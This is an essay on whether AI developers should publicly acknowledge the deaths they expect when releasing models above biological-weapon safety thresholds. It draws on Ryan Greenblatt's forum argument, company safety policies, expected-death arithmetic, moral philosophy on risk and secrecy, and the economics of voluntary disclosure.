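# Should AI companies publicly acknowledge the deaths they expect from releasing a model above a safety threshold?

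## The proposal, the two objections and the terms they use

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety policies. These policies list abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping an amateur produce a biological weapon, and commit the company to particular safeguards once a model has them. A safety threshold is the level of dangerous capability or risk at which such a policy, or a law, calls for stronger safeguards or no release.

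In June 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, posted a comment on an online forum about companies that release a model above a safety threshold without the required safeguards. He argued that if a company does this because it believes the benefits outweigh the lives lost, it should say so openly, state the deaths it expects and defend the choice. Replies raised two objections, that a public statement could itself encourage people to try to misuse the model and that no company's lawyers would approve it.

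### What a threshold is for

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic matched each level of capability with the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

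The level at issue in mid-2025 was ASL-3. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The forecasting essay *AI and Biological Risk* puts a higher threshold at the point where a model can substantially help experts develop new threats such as pandemic-capable agents.

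The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the threshold, or if it had passed the threshold and had the required safeguards. If a model turned out to need safeguards that Anthropic could not provide immediately, the company committed to reducing the risk to acceptable levels until it could.

A threshold of this kind describes what a model can do and for whom, not how many deaths to expect from its release. A company may expect very few deaths from a model above the threshold if the safeguards are strong, and some deaths from a model below it.

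### Greenblatt's comment

Greenblatt complained about three models then on the market (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4). He thought it plausible that each was above its maker's threshold for helping amateurs with such weapons, chiefly biological ones, and none had the safeguards that a model above the threshold should have. He put the chance that o3 was above its threshold at perhaps 35% if it was well-elicited, meaning that testers had worked hard to draw out its full ability. He added that he was not an expert in some of the relevant fields and that much of his understanding was second-hand.

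Greenblatt's reasons were that the models outperformed expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which he considered perhaps the best available test of the most relevant ability, and that no company had published a transparent test that could rule the danger out. The closest was a trial in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped people draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Anthropic concluded from the result that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3 safeguards. Greenblatt objected that outsiders could not tell why Anthropic had chosen its pass mark, why a low score should rule out the most worrying routes to an attack, or whether the participants had learned to use the model well. The trial also did not cover o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. He still thought Anthropic had done the best job of the three companies.

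One reader disputed the premise, arguing that companies had good reason to set their thresholds high and that the gap between their claims and their evidence was mostly a failure of the tests. The same reader was puzzled that Anthropic could rule out the risk for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight developers by the research organisation Epoch AI, lends some support to the doubts about testing. It reports that models quickly reach the top of the public benchmarks, and that it is unclear what a top score implies about real weapons.

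Greenblatt then argued that the companies should have acknowledged their uncertainty in specific terms, ideally as numbers. They should also have hired outside experts with no stake in the result to audit the decision and publish their own views, including how unsure they were. He thought publishing far more detail about the decisive tests might have worked instead, though he understood that companies feared such detail would help attackers. If a company was not ready to deploy the safeguards and thought going ahead was worth the expected deaths, he said, it should have publicly acknowledged the level of fatalities and explained why weakening its policy was good on balance.

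A company could meet this demand for candour and still release the model. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a companion essay of 9 June, Greenblatt (2025) argued that releasing some models with downloadable parameters would kill many people in expectation but would probably still do more good than harm, because outside researchers could use them to reduce larger dangers later. He could accept a company substantially weakening its commitments on these weapons if it made a clear public case that discussed the real downsides, but he thought it unlikely that any company would.

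### The two replies

The reply about publicity was that more people would try to use a model to help with such weapons if the public knew it could, especially after media coverage. Some might have no malicious intent and only want to see whether it was possible, but their attempts would still be dangerous. Knowing which tasks the model was good at could also make it easier to misuse. The central worry is usually called an attention hazard, which means that drawing attention to a harmful possibility leads someone to pursue it, even if nobody has revealed technical details.

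The commenter still thought that companies, given their strong conflict of interest, should at least report to a third party, and that this party should decide whether a public acknowledgement was wise. The third party would therefore control whether the public heard anything, whereas the outside auditors Greenblatt had asked for would publish what they thought.

Greenblatt acknowledged this danger in the companion essay, conceding that his own writing might draw more attention to AI-assisted bioterrorism. He still thought public discussion was worthwhile, though not obviously so.

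The legal reply was only two sentences long. Its author could not imagine a company's legal team approving such a statement, even if the benefits of release clearly outweighed the harms. This is a claim about what companies will do, and it doesn't settle what they should do. It also needs a separate answer from the worry about publicity. A law protecting companies that make these statements would not stop the statements from attracting attackers, and a lawyer would not be reassured by proof that they attract none.

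### Three situations that people confuse

Greenblatt's evidence and his request about deaths fit different circumstances, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

When a company concludes that a model has crossed a capability threshold and puts the required safeguards in place, its policy has worked as designed. The remaining question is how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold and a separate Safeguards Report on the protections. An internal group reviews both and assesses the remaining risk. Outsiders may have little information about this. A later review of company reports, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found decent evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic that their protections were robust, almost no information from Google DeepMind, and a mention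 of "filters" from xAI with no explanation of what they were.

In other cases the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic had not found that Claude Opus 4 crossed it, but had determined that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", according to the announcement quoted by Epoch AI. It therefore applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Greenblatt argued that the makers of o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 should have been equally unsure about those models, and had released them without the corresponding protection.

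In the remaining case, a knowing release, the company believes that the risk left after safeguards exceeds its own limit and releases the model anyway. The proposal about expected deaths concerns this case most directly, since only here has the company accepted a risk that it should avoid under its own policy. In June 2025, each of the three companies maintained that its model was below the threshold. If they believed that, Greenblatt's condition did not apply to them and their fault, if any, was overconfidence.

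Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company's decision-makers knew the risk when they released a model or were overconfident about its safety. Either way, the public can see the same capable model, lack of special safeguards and statement that the tests raised no alarm. The request to acknowledge deaths therefore depends more on the request for auditors than it first appears. Unless someone can check the company's internal assessment, the company can avoid the duty to acknowledge expected deaths by never admitting that the condition for it holds.

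A company can also change the limit. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledged the change and met several other conditions. A release that would have broken the old rule then complies with the new one but puts the same people at risk. Greenblatt's wording covers this case too, because he asked companies to explain why weakening their policies was justified.

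### Expected deaths and kinds of risk

Expected deaths are a forecast average. To get the figure, multiply the probability of each possible outcome by the deaths in it and add the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sees three possible outcomes in the year after a release:

| Outcome | Probability | Deaths | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.9% | 0 | 0 |
| A small attack | 1% | 50 | 0.5 |
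| A pandemic | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The total is about 1,000 expected deaths, although the company thinks it almost 99% likely that nobody will die. Nearly all of the expected deaths come from the possible pandemic. If the company had put the chance of a pandemic at 0.01%, the total would have been about 100. In Greenblatt's own estimates for open-weight models, most of the deaths also come from a small chance of a catastrophe. The headline that a company "expects to kill 1,000 people" would be technically correct but would mislead most readers.

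A company can also estimate expected deaths when it cannot rule out that its model is above the threshold. If it thinks there is a 35% chance that the model is above the threshold, and that the release would lead to 1,000 expected deaths if so and none otherwise, the expected number of deaths is 350. The quantified uncertainty that Greenblatt requests would therefore provide part of what a death estimate needs.

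Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from having the model. It gives another way to reach a total:

expected deaths = people who try × uplift per person × average deaths per success

Suppose 200 people a year try to cause an outbreak, and a successful attempt kills 100,000 people on average. If the model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000, the uplift is 5 in 100,000. The model then adds an expected 0.01 successful attacks a year, and the expected toll is again 1,000 deaths a year.

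The attention hazard affects the estimate by increasing the number of people who try. Suppose that the company announces its 1,000 expected deaths and the publicity leads another 200 people to try. Each adds the full chance of 6 in 100,000, because they would have done nothing without the announcement. Together they add 1,200 expected deaths, more than the company announced. The figure of 200 is hypothetical, but the example shows why a small effect on behaviour could matter, and why an honest estimate would have to count the consequences of publishing it.

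Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. Classifiers, for example, are programs that detect and block dangerous requests. If adding them cuts expected deaths from 1,000 to 100, the residual risk is 100 expected deaths. Blocking 90% of dangerous requests would not necessarily cut expected deaths by 90%, because the people who get past the classifiers may be the most capable and determined.

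The number of expected deaths also depends on what the release is compared with. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever other developers do. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to that from models already available. If a rival has released a similar model without safeguards, most would-be attackers can use that one, so a release with an absolute toll of 1,000 deaths might have a marginal toll of only 50.

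A developer can report either figure honestly, but the two support different arguments. The marginal figure is the natural one for deciding whether a single release makes the world worse. But if several developers each point to the others, each can report a small number while their models together pose a large risk. Greenblatt made this point later in 2025, when OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. He said the tests indicated fairly strongly that it was not much more dangerous than its open competitors, but that the overall level of risk mattered more for avoiding a race to the bottom. Anthropic has since begun publishing periodic Risk Reports on its models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer thezvi described the purpose of these reports as being candid about the whole picture, including cases where a model poses absolute risk but adds little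 at the margin.

### What a company could disclose

"Acknowledgement" here means a public statement by a company that it expects its release to cause harm, with or without a number and a justification. A company could publish four separate things, and it could stop after any of them:

- The crossing: the model has reached a safety threshold, or the company cannot rule out that it has.
- The missing safeguard: the policy calls for a protection that the model does not have.
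- The number: the expected deaths, with a range and a statement of whether they are absolute or marginal.
- The reasons: why the company believes that the benefits justify the release.

A company that discloses only that its model crossed the safety threshold has not acknowledged any expected harm, since its safeguards may be adequate. Admitting that a safeguard is missing comes closer, and saying that it expects some deaths is an acknowledgement even without a figure. Greenblatt wanted companies to give both the number and the reasons. In a knowing release, a company would find it hard to state these without also revealing that the model crossed the threshold and that a safeguard is missing.

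The two objections apply to different parts of this list. The worry about publicity applies most strongly to the crossing and the missing safeguard, because a would-be attacker would learn from them that the model can help him and that less stands in his way. The death estimate would give him little he could use, though it may attract a lot of press coverage. The legal objection is probably strongest against the estimate and the reasons, because the company would be stating in writing that it foresaw deaths and went ahead. A company could also give all four items to an outside body and publish only some of them, leaving that body to judge whether the published part is misleading.

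## Ethical arguments for and against acknowledgement

Suppose an AI company expects a release to kill 2,000 people over the next year and sincerely believes it will save 5,000, mostly by speeding up medical research. Its own policy requires a safeguard that is not ready, and it thinks waiting would lead to more deaths than the safeguard would prevent. A real company could hardly know these figures with confidence, but assuming them separates the ethical question from the forecasting one. The company must decide whether to release the model and whether to tell the public what it expects.

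The case has two versions. In the scattered version, many people use the model for small attacks, which almost certainly kill about 2,000 people in total. In the pandemic version, there is a 0.2% chance of an outbreak that kills a million people, and otherwise nobody dies. If the danger falls equally on all 8 billion people, each person's risk of death is 1 in 4 million in both versions. Some moral theories still treat the two very differently.

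### The publicity test

People have reason to be suspicious of a policy that affects them and works only while they don't know about it. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known version of this argument in a 1795 essay on peace between states. He held that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if the agent could not reveal the principle behind it without defeating its purpose. One of his examples is a state that promises to aid an ally but intends to break any promise that becomes too dangerous to keep. Kant considered this policy illegitimate because, if the state announced it, others would refuse to ally with it or would band together against it.

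An AI company's safety policy is like the promise in this example. If the company's real principle is to release a model without the required safeguards whenever it judges the benefits large enough, anyone who relied on the policy would stop once they learned this. The company can avoid the problem by announcing the exception in advance, as OpenAI did when it reserved the right to relax its requirements in response to a rival.

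Later philosophers adapted the idea. John Rawls required people choosing the principles of a just society to assume that everyone would know them. Sissela Bok applied the test to lying, and asked whether the liar's excuse would satisfy reasonable people, including those deceived. Bok's question is useful here because it concerns the quality of the company's reasons. The company could say openly that it expected to save more people than it killed, and many listeners might accept that. It would be much less comfortable saying that it released the model early to avoid losing customers.

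The test is harder to apply when publicity would defeat the policy for a reason unrelated to injustice. The company may fear that an announcement would lead more people to attempt attacks, in which case secrecy would protect the public. Police raids also need secrecy, and few people think them unjust for that reason. The police can still publish the general rule that a court may authorise a raid without warning.

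By the same reasoning, the company could publish a rule stating when it will release a model despite expected deaths and which details it will withhold. People could then object to the rule even if they never learned how the company had applied it to a particular model. If the company also hides the rule because it expects the public to object, it fails Kant's test.

Passing Kant's publicity test proves much less than failing it, because a policy can be made public and still be unjust. Kant pointed out that someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide his plans. If a large AI company could announce 2,000 expected deaths without losing customers or permission to operate, its openness might only show how little anyone could do about it.

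### What people who bear the risk are owed

Most victims of a chemical attack or an engineered pandemic would never have used the model. The philosophical literature on what such people are owed draws heavily on contractualism, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that we should treat people according to principles they could not reasonably reject. In T. M. Scanlon's version, we compare individuals' complaints one at a time and may not add up many small benefits to outweigh one person's grave loss. On this view, the sum a company would naturally put in an acknowledgement, 5,000 lives saved minus 2,000 lost, does not by itself justify the release to someone who dies.

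Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risks. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million chance, over a lifetime, of severe injury from falling aircraft parts. Ex ante contractualists assess each person's complaint before anyone knows who will be hurt, and discount it by the low probability of injury. Each complaint is therefore tiny, and air travel is permissible. Ex post contractualists reason that someone will almost certainly be injured, and give that person's complaint full weight even though nobody yet knows who it will be. Without compensation, they would have to prohibit air travel.

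Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante view. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's argument using a choice between two vaccines for a million children who will otherwise die. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one leg in each child. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. Someone who cared only about a particular child would choose the riskier vaccine for that child. Frick argues that because this is true of every child, we can justify choosing it to each of them, including those who die, by saying that we did what was best for them given what we knew.

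The company could make a similar argument if the people it endangers are also the people it expects to save. If the release saves 5,000 lives and takes 2,000 among the same 8 billion people, each person's chance of dying falls by about 1 in 2.7 million. The argument fails if the benefits go to other people. New drugs may reach patients in rich countries first, while a pandemic would also kill people who cannot afford the drugs. An ex ante contractualist would then compare the strongest claim on each side, and a patient facing certain death without the drug has a far stronger claim than someone facing a 1 in 4 million risk. The release would still be permissible on this view, but the company could no longer tell everyone that it acted in their interest.

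Rüger argues that the ex ante view permits too much. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25. The heavy glass would stop the bullets, but splinters would permanently disfigure the people behind it, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5 on a ten-point scale. If you can see who is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save that person. If the boxes are opaque and you can't tell who is in the ordinary one, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 when the villain shoots the ordinary box and 9.52 when he shoots the others, so on Frick's view you should let one hostage die. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

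The same problem would arise if the model saved everyone some time but saved no lives. A modest convenience could outweigh a 1 in 4 million risk of death for each person, and an ex ante contractualist would then have to accept 2,000 expected deaths. Frick himself concedes that the view sometimes goes too far when many lives are at stake, and would supplement it with other principles, such as concern for people's overall well-being.

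On the ex post view, the kind of benefit matters much more. If the release brings only convenience, the complaint of someone who dies easily outweighs that benefit. If the release saves lives, people on both sides have equally grave complaints. Scanlon allowed numbers to break such a tie, although other philosophers dispute his argument for this. That would favour the 5,000 over the 2,000, but only if the sick have as strong a claim to be rescued by the company as everyone else has not to be killed with its help, which many people would deny.

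The difference between scattered deaths and a pandemic also matters here. Endörfer suggests that the full-sized complaint applies only when harm is foreseeable, meaning that the probability of at least one victim is close to one. In the pandemic version that probability is only 0.2%, so even an ex post contractualist might discount the complaints. Endörfer also offers a rule of thumb that a harm is expected if each of n people faces a risk of about 1 in n. The pandemic version easily meets this standard, since a risk of 1 in 4 million is 2,000 times higher than 1 in 8 billion. Under both standards, 2,000 expected deaths are foreseeable when accidents strike people independently, but the standards give different results when a single event may kill a million people at once. It would be strange if a company owed the public less justification because it had concentrated the danger in one catastrophe.

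Several philosophers look for a position between the two. Jussi Suikkanen counts both the harms that occur and the risks that people live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk instead of by what the decision-maker knows. On this view, if a capable terrorist group were already waiting for such a model, the company's ignorance would not weaken the victims' complaints. According to *Contractualism and risk preferences* (2020), people differ in how much risk they will accept, so some could reasonably reject any single limit. That would include a threshold the company set for itself.

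Sven Ove Hansson starts from rights instead of complaints, giving everyone a presumptive right not to be exposed to risk. Others may override that right only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Ethical review of clinical trials follows a similarly strict standard, under which the benefit to each participant should outweigh the risk to that same participant. By this standard, the company's decision to release the model is hardest to justify to people who share the danger of a pandemic but have no access to the medicines.

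None of these views directly requires a public statement. A principle can be impossible to reasonably reject even if nobody ever hears it defended. But whether a release is permissible can depend on facts that only the company may know. Endörfer reports an argument by Yunmeng Cai that people can reject a risky practice if a similar benefit was available at lower risk. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is true of the release without knowing that a safeguard was missing and how long it would have taken to add. The answer also depends on what kind of benefit the company expects and who will receive it, so acknowledging only the two totals would leave out much of what matters.

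Endörfer compares two compensation schemes for injuries from falling aircraft parts. One pays $500,000 to anyone injured, and the other pays 50 cents in advance to everyone at risk. If the chance of injury is one in a million, the schemes have the same expected value, and an ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer the first. Endörfer finds it callous to tell a farmer who has lost an arm that his 50 cents settled the matter. If a life is valued at $10 million, the equivalent advance payment in the company's case is $2.50 per person. A company could claim that free access to its chatbot is worth more than that to almost everyone, but a bereaved family would be right to find this inadequate. Even a large payment after a death would help only the survivors, because no sum can leave the person who died as well off as before.

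### When the company that decides also profits

The company in the example is sincere, but it also earns money from the release. If it has overestimated the lives saved by a factor of three, the true figure is about 1,700 and the release kills more people than it saves. The company collects the revenue either way, and almost all of those who die are strangers. This can distort the estimate even if the staff are honest, because they can examine unwelcome assumptions more closely than welcome ones.

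The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics*, noticed the same tendency in professions that allowed themselves exceptions to ordinary moral rules. He thought these exceptions usually served the convenience of individuals more than the interest of the community. He also observed that social disapproval cannot restrain an act that nobody knows about. If a company acknowledged the deaths it expected, people with no stake in the release could examine its estimates and object to them.

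Greenblatt went further in his essay on models with downloadable parameters. He called releasing one with a reasonable chance of being above the threshold a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless the decision was made by an impartial and legitimate third party, such as a reasonably informed and representative citizens' assembly. If he is right, publishing honest figures does not give a company the right to make this decision alone. The company's profit motive is also a reason to doubt the acknowledgement itself, since the company would choose which benefits to count and how to describe them.

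### The case for secrecy

Sidgwick is also the source of the classic argument for saying nothing. A utilitarian judges acts by their consequences, and publicity can make an otherwise beneficial act do more harm than good. Sidgwick therefore accepted that it can be right to do in secret, or to recommend privately, what it would be wrong to advocate openly. He knew that most people would find this paradoxical, and concluded that utilitarians should keep the doctrine fairly quiet.

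The company expects the release to save 3,000 more people than it kills. If it announces the 2,000 expected deaths, a public outcry may force it to withdraw the model, or the news may attract attackers. If it expects these effects to lead to more deaths than the announcement would prevent, then on Sidgwick's reasoning it should release the model and keep the figure secret.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, arguing that his conclusion seems to follow from any theory that judges acts by their results. Bernard Williams had condemned it as "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. The phrase suggests a ruling class that acts on one morality and teaches its subjects another. A few executives who secretly weigh the lives of 8 billion people would resemble that class.

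But a company can withhold a forecast without having a secret morality. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls a moral theory esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it in their decisions. The company could be acting on a principle that everyone knows and accepts, such as that nobody should publish information that helps terrorists. Doctors likewise keep their patients' secrets under a public rule of confidentiality. Williams's charge fits a company that also hides its principle, for instance by publishing a policy against such releases while its executives follow a private rule that allows them.

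Sidgwick's own conditions are difficult for the company to meet. He allowed a person to break a generally useful rule if few others were likely to do the same, and gave the example of celibacy. Universal celibacy would be a disaster, but a few people may safely choose it because the desire to have children does not depend on believing that celibacy is wrong. People's reluctance to lie, however, depends on thinking it wrong, and will fade if they come to regard convenient lies as legitimate. Sidgwick thought a conscientious person could very rarely be confident that approving such an exception would do no harm on the whole.

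AI developers are few, watch each other closely and face similar commercial pressures, so an argument that justifies silence for one will usually justify it for its rivals. If five companies each conceal 2,000 expected deaths, the public may face as many as 10,000 without having heard of any. Concealment would probably become common, which would put it outside Sidgwick's exception for acts that remain unusual.

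Secrecy also damages trust if outsiders discover the reasoning behind it. Singer had suggested giving roughly 10% of income to charity, which the economist Bryan Caplan thought was far less than utilitarianism demands. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, Caplan writes that he suspected Singer of understating his real view to avoid alienating people, and that he took Singer's defence of secrecy as strong confirmation. Whether or not Caplan was right about Singer, a company known to accept Sidgwick's argument would face the same suspicion. Even when it truthfully announced that a later model was safe, listeners would have to ask whether it would say the same of a dangerous one.

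The philosophical disagreement is narrower than Williams's phrase suggests. *Publicity in morality*, a reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, notes that they accept strong consequentialist reasons for transparency in most circumstances. Their position would justify the company's silence only if its case were exceptional, and the company would have to decide that in private, with its own revenue at stake and without hearing from anyone who might disagree.

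### Silence and deception

A company might reject Sidgwick's reasoning and still decline to publish its estimate. Most people think lying is wrong, but few think that everyone must volunteer everything they know. On this view, the company must not claim that the model is safe, but it has no duty to announce the 2,000 deaths it expects.

This argument is more persuasive when applied to a bystander than to someone who creates the danger. A walker who notices a missing plank in a bridge perhaps ought to warn others, but a contractor who removed the plank plainly must. The company is in the contractor's position. A warning would be less useful to most individuals here, though, because they cannot avoid a pandemic as they can avoid a bridge. Governments and businesses could do more, such as stockpiling protective equipment or checking orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

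When a company has published a safety policy, people will reasonably take an ordinary release as a sign that the model is below the threshold or has the required safeguards. If neither is true, a company that says nothing allows its policy to mislead them. Sidgwick's two utilitarian grounds for prohibiting falsehood, the harm to the people misled and the loss of general confidence in what others say, also apply to this kind of silence.

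Concealment is easier to defend when nobody expects to be told the truth. Sidgwick thought a utilitarian might justifiably lie about how he had voted, because the secret ballot exists to stop others from finding out. If people come to distrust all such answers, votes are only easier to keep secret. Similarly, if everyone understood that AI companies never comment on expected deaths, a company's silence would mislead nobody. But a company that has promised safeguards cannot rely on such an understanding to hide that they are missing.

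The duty not to deceive therefore requires some of what Greenblatt asked for. The company must correct the impression left by its policy by disclosing that the model has crossed the threshold and that a safeguard is missing. Under this duty, it doesn't have to publish a death estimate unless it has said something the estimate would contradict, such as that the expected harm is negligible. An obligation to publish the estimate and its reasons for releasing the model would otherwise need a different basis, such as the duty to warn or the public's claim to a justification. However, the two facts the company must disclose are also the most useful to an attacker.

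### Foreseen deaths and other people's crimes

Many moral traditions distinguish harm that a person intends from harm that they only foresee, and the doctrine of double effect makes the distinction precise. In one standard version, a person may cause a foreseen harm if the act is not wrong in itself, they intend the harm neither as an end nor as a means, and the good at stake is important enough to justify it. The company's plan meets the condition about intention, because the company does not want anyone to die and would still obtain every benefit it hoped for if all the attacks failed.

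Under the doctrine of double effect, the company must still weigh the deaths, because the good it seeks has to be important enough to justify them. Acknowledging foreseen deaths would not make them intended. Writing down an estimate of 2,000 deaths would create a record of what the company knew without changing its aims.

A company's silence about the deaths it expects may be harder to excuse than its decision to release the model. Suppose the company hides the expected deaths because it thinks the authorities would block the release if they found out. Although the deaths are a side effect of its plan, it is using the public's ignorance as a means to carry out that plan. If the company deliberately misleads people in order to proceed, it cannot claim that it merely foresaw the deception.

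James Lenman's article *Contractualism and risk imposition* discusses double effect alongside a principle that gives moral weight to the aims an action is consistent with, whatever the person intended. Under this principle, the company's conduct would matter more than its good intentions. Releasing the model may be consistent with the aim of keeping people alive if the company has taken every precaution it reasonably could. The release is much harder to reconcile with that aim if the company left out a cheap safeguard to meet a launch date.

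Other people commit the murders, and they bear the heaviest responsibility. We do not usually hold shopkeepers responsible for selling kitchen knives, even though they know a few customers will use them to kill. But a shopkeeper has normally made no promise about safeguards, and has no estimate of how many lives such safeguards would save. Others can also be to blame alongside an attacker. In Rüger's hostage example, the villain fires every shot, yet Rüger still thinks that the person choosing between the boxes can choose wrongly. That person had to choose under threat, whereas the company could have postponed the release.

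Attackers will not warn their victims, so the company may be the only party that can. This is a reason to acknowledge the expected deaths publicly, but attackers can also read the warning. A carmaker's announcement that a brake is faulty does not make the brake more likely to fail, whereas a person considering an attack may respond to an announcement that a model is dangerous. The company should consider this when deciding what to say and to whom, and it can do so without pretending that its decision to release the model would have nothing to do with the deaths.

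### What acknowledgement cannot do

An acknowledgement does not make a wrongful release permissible. Suppose a company expects its model to kill 2,000 people and save only 200. If it said so openly, it could not be accused of deception, but releasing the model would still be wrong. Conversely, if a release is justified, hiding the expected deaths may wrong the public without making the release unjustified. The company can therefore answer objections to its silence by making a statement, but it cannot answer objections to the deaths that way.

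Telling people about a risk does not mean they have consented to it, because consent requires a chance to refuse. A pandemic caused with the model's help could kill people who have never used it, and they have no way to refuse that risk. A customer who accepts the company's terms of service can at most accept the risk to himself, not the risk to his neighbours.

Asking everyone for consent would not be a workable alternative. *Risk Ethics* explains that the obvious way to extend contract theories to risky actions is to require the consent of everyone involved. If that meant actual consent, one person could veto air travel, and perhaps any activity with a small chance of killing a stranger. Contractualists avoid this by asking what people could reasonably reject, but such hypothetical agreement tests a justification and does not mean that anyone has actually agreed.

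A citizens' assembly of the kind Greenblatt mentioned would come closer, because it could turn the company down. The assembly would need the estimate of 2,000 deaths to decide, so the company would first have to disclose it in some form. Even then, the assembly would be authorising a risk on behalf of people who might have voted against it, and if its members all came from one country, most of the people at risk would have no representative.

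## Strategic incentives to speak, stay silent or avoid measuring

A company may agree that it owes the public an honest estimate of the deaths it expects and still lose money, staff or political influence by publishing one. Economists have studied a similar problem since the early 1980s, asking when sellers will voluntarily reveal something unfavourable about their products, and at first they were optimistic that sellers would.

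### Why silence looks like bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds at most 100, and they know the seller has counted. He can't lie, but he can withhold information. If he says nothing, sensible buyers conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they conclude that it holds exactly six. He gains nothing by being vague, so he states the true number. Grossman gave the seller no competitors or repeat customers so that his incentive to hide the truth would be as strong as possible.

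Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can conceal any of them but not falsify them. The buyer assumes that any information the salesman withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Suppose four AI labs release models on the same day, expecting 0, 100, 500 and 2,000 deaths. Observers know these four figures but not which lab each belongs to, and they think worse of a lab the more deaths they believe it expects. If all four stay silent, observers assume each lab expects the average, 650 deaths. The three labs expecting fewer deaths therefore gain by disclosing their figures, and observers can then infer that the silent lab expects 2,000.

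Disclosure can take longer with other figures. If the third lab expected 900 deaths, the average would be 750, and only the two safest labs would gain by speaking immediately. Once they had spoken, observers would assume 1,450 deaths for each of the other two, so the third lab would speak as well.

If labs behaved like this, nobody would need to demand acknowledgements from them. But firms do withhold bad news, and much of the later theory tries to explain how they get away with it.

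### The cost of speaking

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the theory. For an AI lab, this might include hostile press coverage, attention from attackers and legal liability. Suppose speaking damages a lab's reputation as much as 700 extra expected deaths would, whatever number it announces. The table shows the damage to each lab, measured in expected deaths, if all four stay silent and if only that lab speaks.

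| Deaths the lab expects | All silent | It speaks, at no cost | It speaks, at a cost of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 650 | 0 | 700 |
| 100 | 650 | 100 | 800 |
| 500 | 650 | 500 | 1,200 |
| 2,000 | 650 | 2,000 | 2,700 |

Even the safest lab now does slightly worse by speaking, so nobody speaks.

Publication by most labs can also be stable. Suppose the three safer labs already publish their figures. If the lab expecting 500 deaths stopped, observers would see two silent labs and assume 1,250 deaths for each. That lab would avoid the loss of 700 from publishing but look worse by 750, so it keeps publishing. The two safest labs would lose even more by stopping. The same labs facing the same losses could therefore be almost all open or all silent, depending on what they did before. All four would still prefer general silence, under which each loses only 650, so they have no reason to organise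 a move to publication themselves. A government or a group of large customers might have to start it.

The penalty for disclosure may also depend on what a lab discloses. A lab that expects no deaths has little to be sued or denounced for, so it might announce its estimate without penalty. Observers would then assume that each of the other three labs expects about 867 deaths. The lab expecting 100 would rather disclose, because its estimate plus a penalty equivalent to 700 deaths totals only 800. Observers would then assume 1,250 for each of the two silent labs, and the lab expecting 500 would disclose too, for a total of 1,200. A single lab that could prove its model harmless with little penalty would therefore lead every lab except the worst to disclose.

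Grossman's result requires statements that someone can check afterwards, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor who claims to be the best ulcer specialist in the world tells patients very little, because nobody can verify it. A forecast of expected deaths is closer to the doctor's claim. If a lab puts the chance of a pandemic at 0.01% and none occurs, the true chance might still have been 0.1%. A lab that expects 2,000 deaths could therefore announce 100 with little risk of being caught, which gives observers less reason to believe a lab that honestly announces 100.

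When buyers can't verify quality, Grossman's seller can offer a warranty against something they can observe, such as a car breaking down. A lab could similarly promise to compensate the victims of any attack its model assisted, which would cost little if its forecast of no deaths was right. But at $10 million a life, a pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. No company could pay that, so the promise would be worth least for the deadliest attacks.

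Most people may learn little even from complete disclosure. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of a salesman's data points, and found that the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Developers usually publish a system card that describes a new model's tests, capabilities and safeguards. Few people will read all of it, or all 104 pages of Anthropic's first Risk Report. A company can publish every result and still choose which ones appear in the announcement.

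AI models also differ from apples in who bears the harm. Grossman's buyer pays less for a bad product because he suffers from it himself. Someone choosing between two chatbots bears almost none of the risk that his purchase adds, so any penalty for silence would probably have to come from employees, investors or governments.

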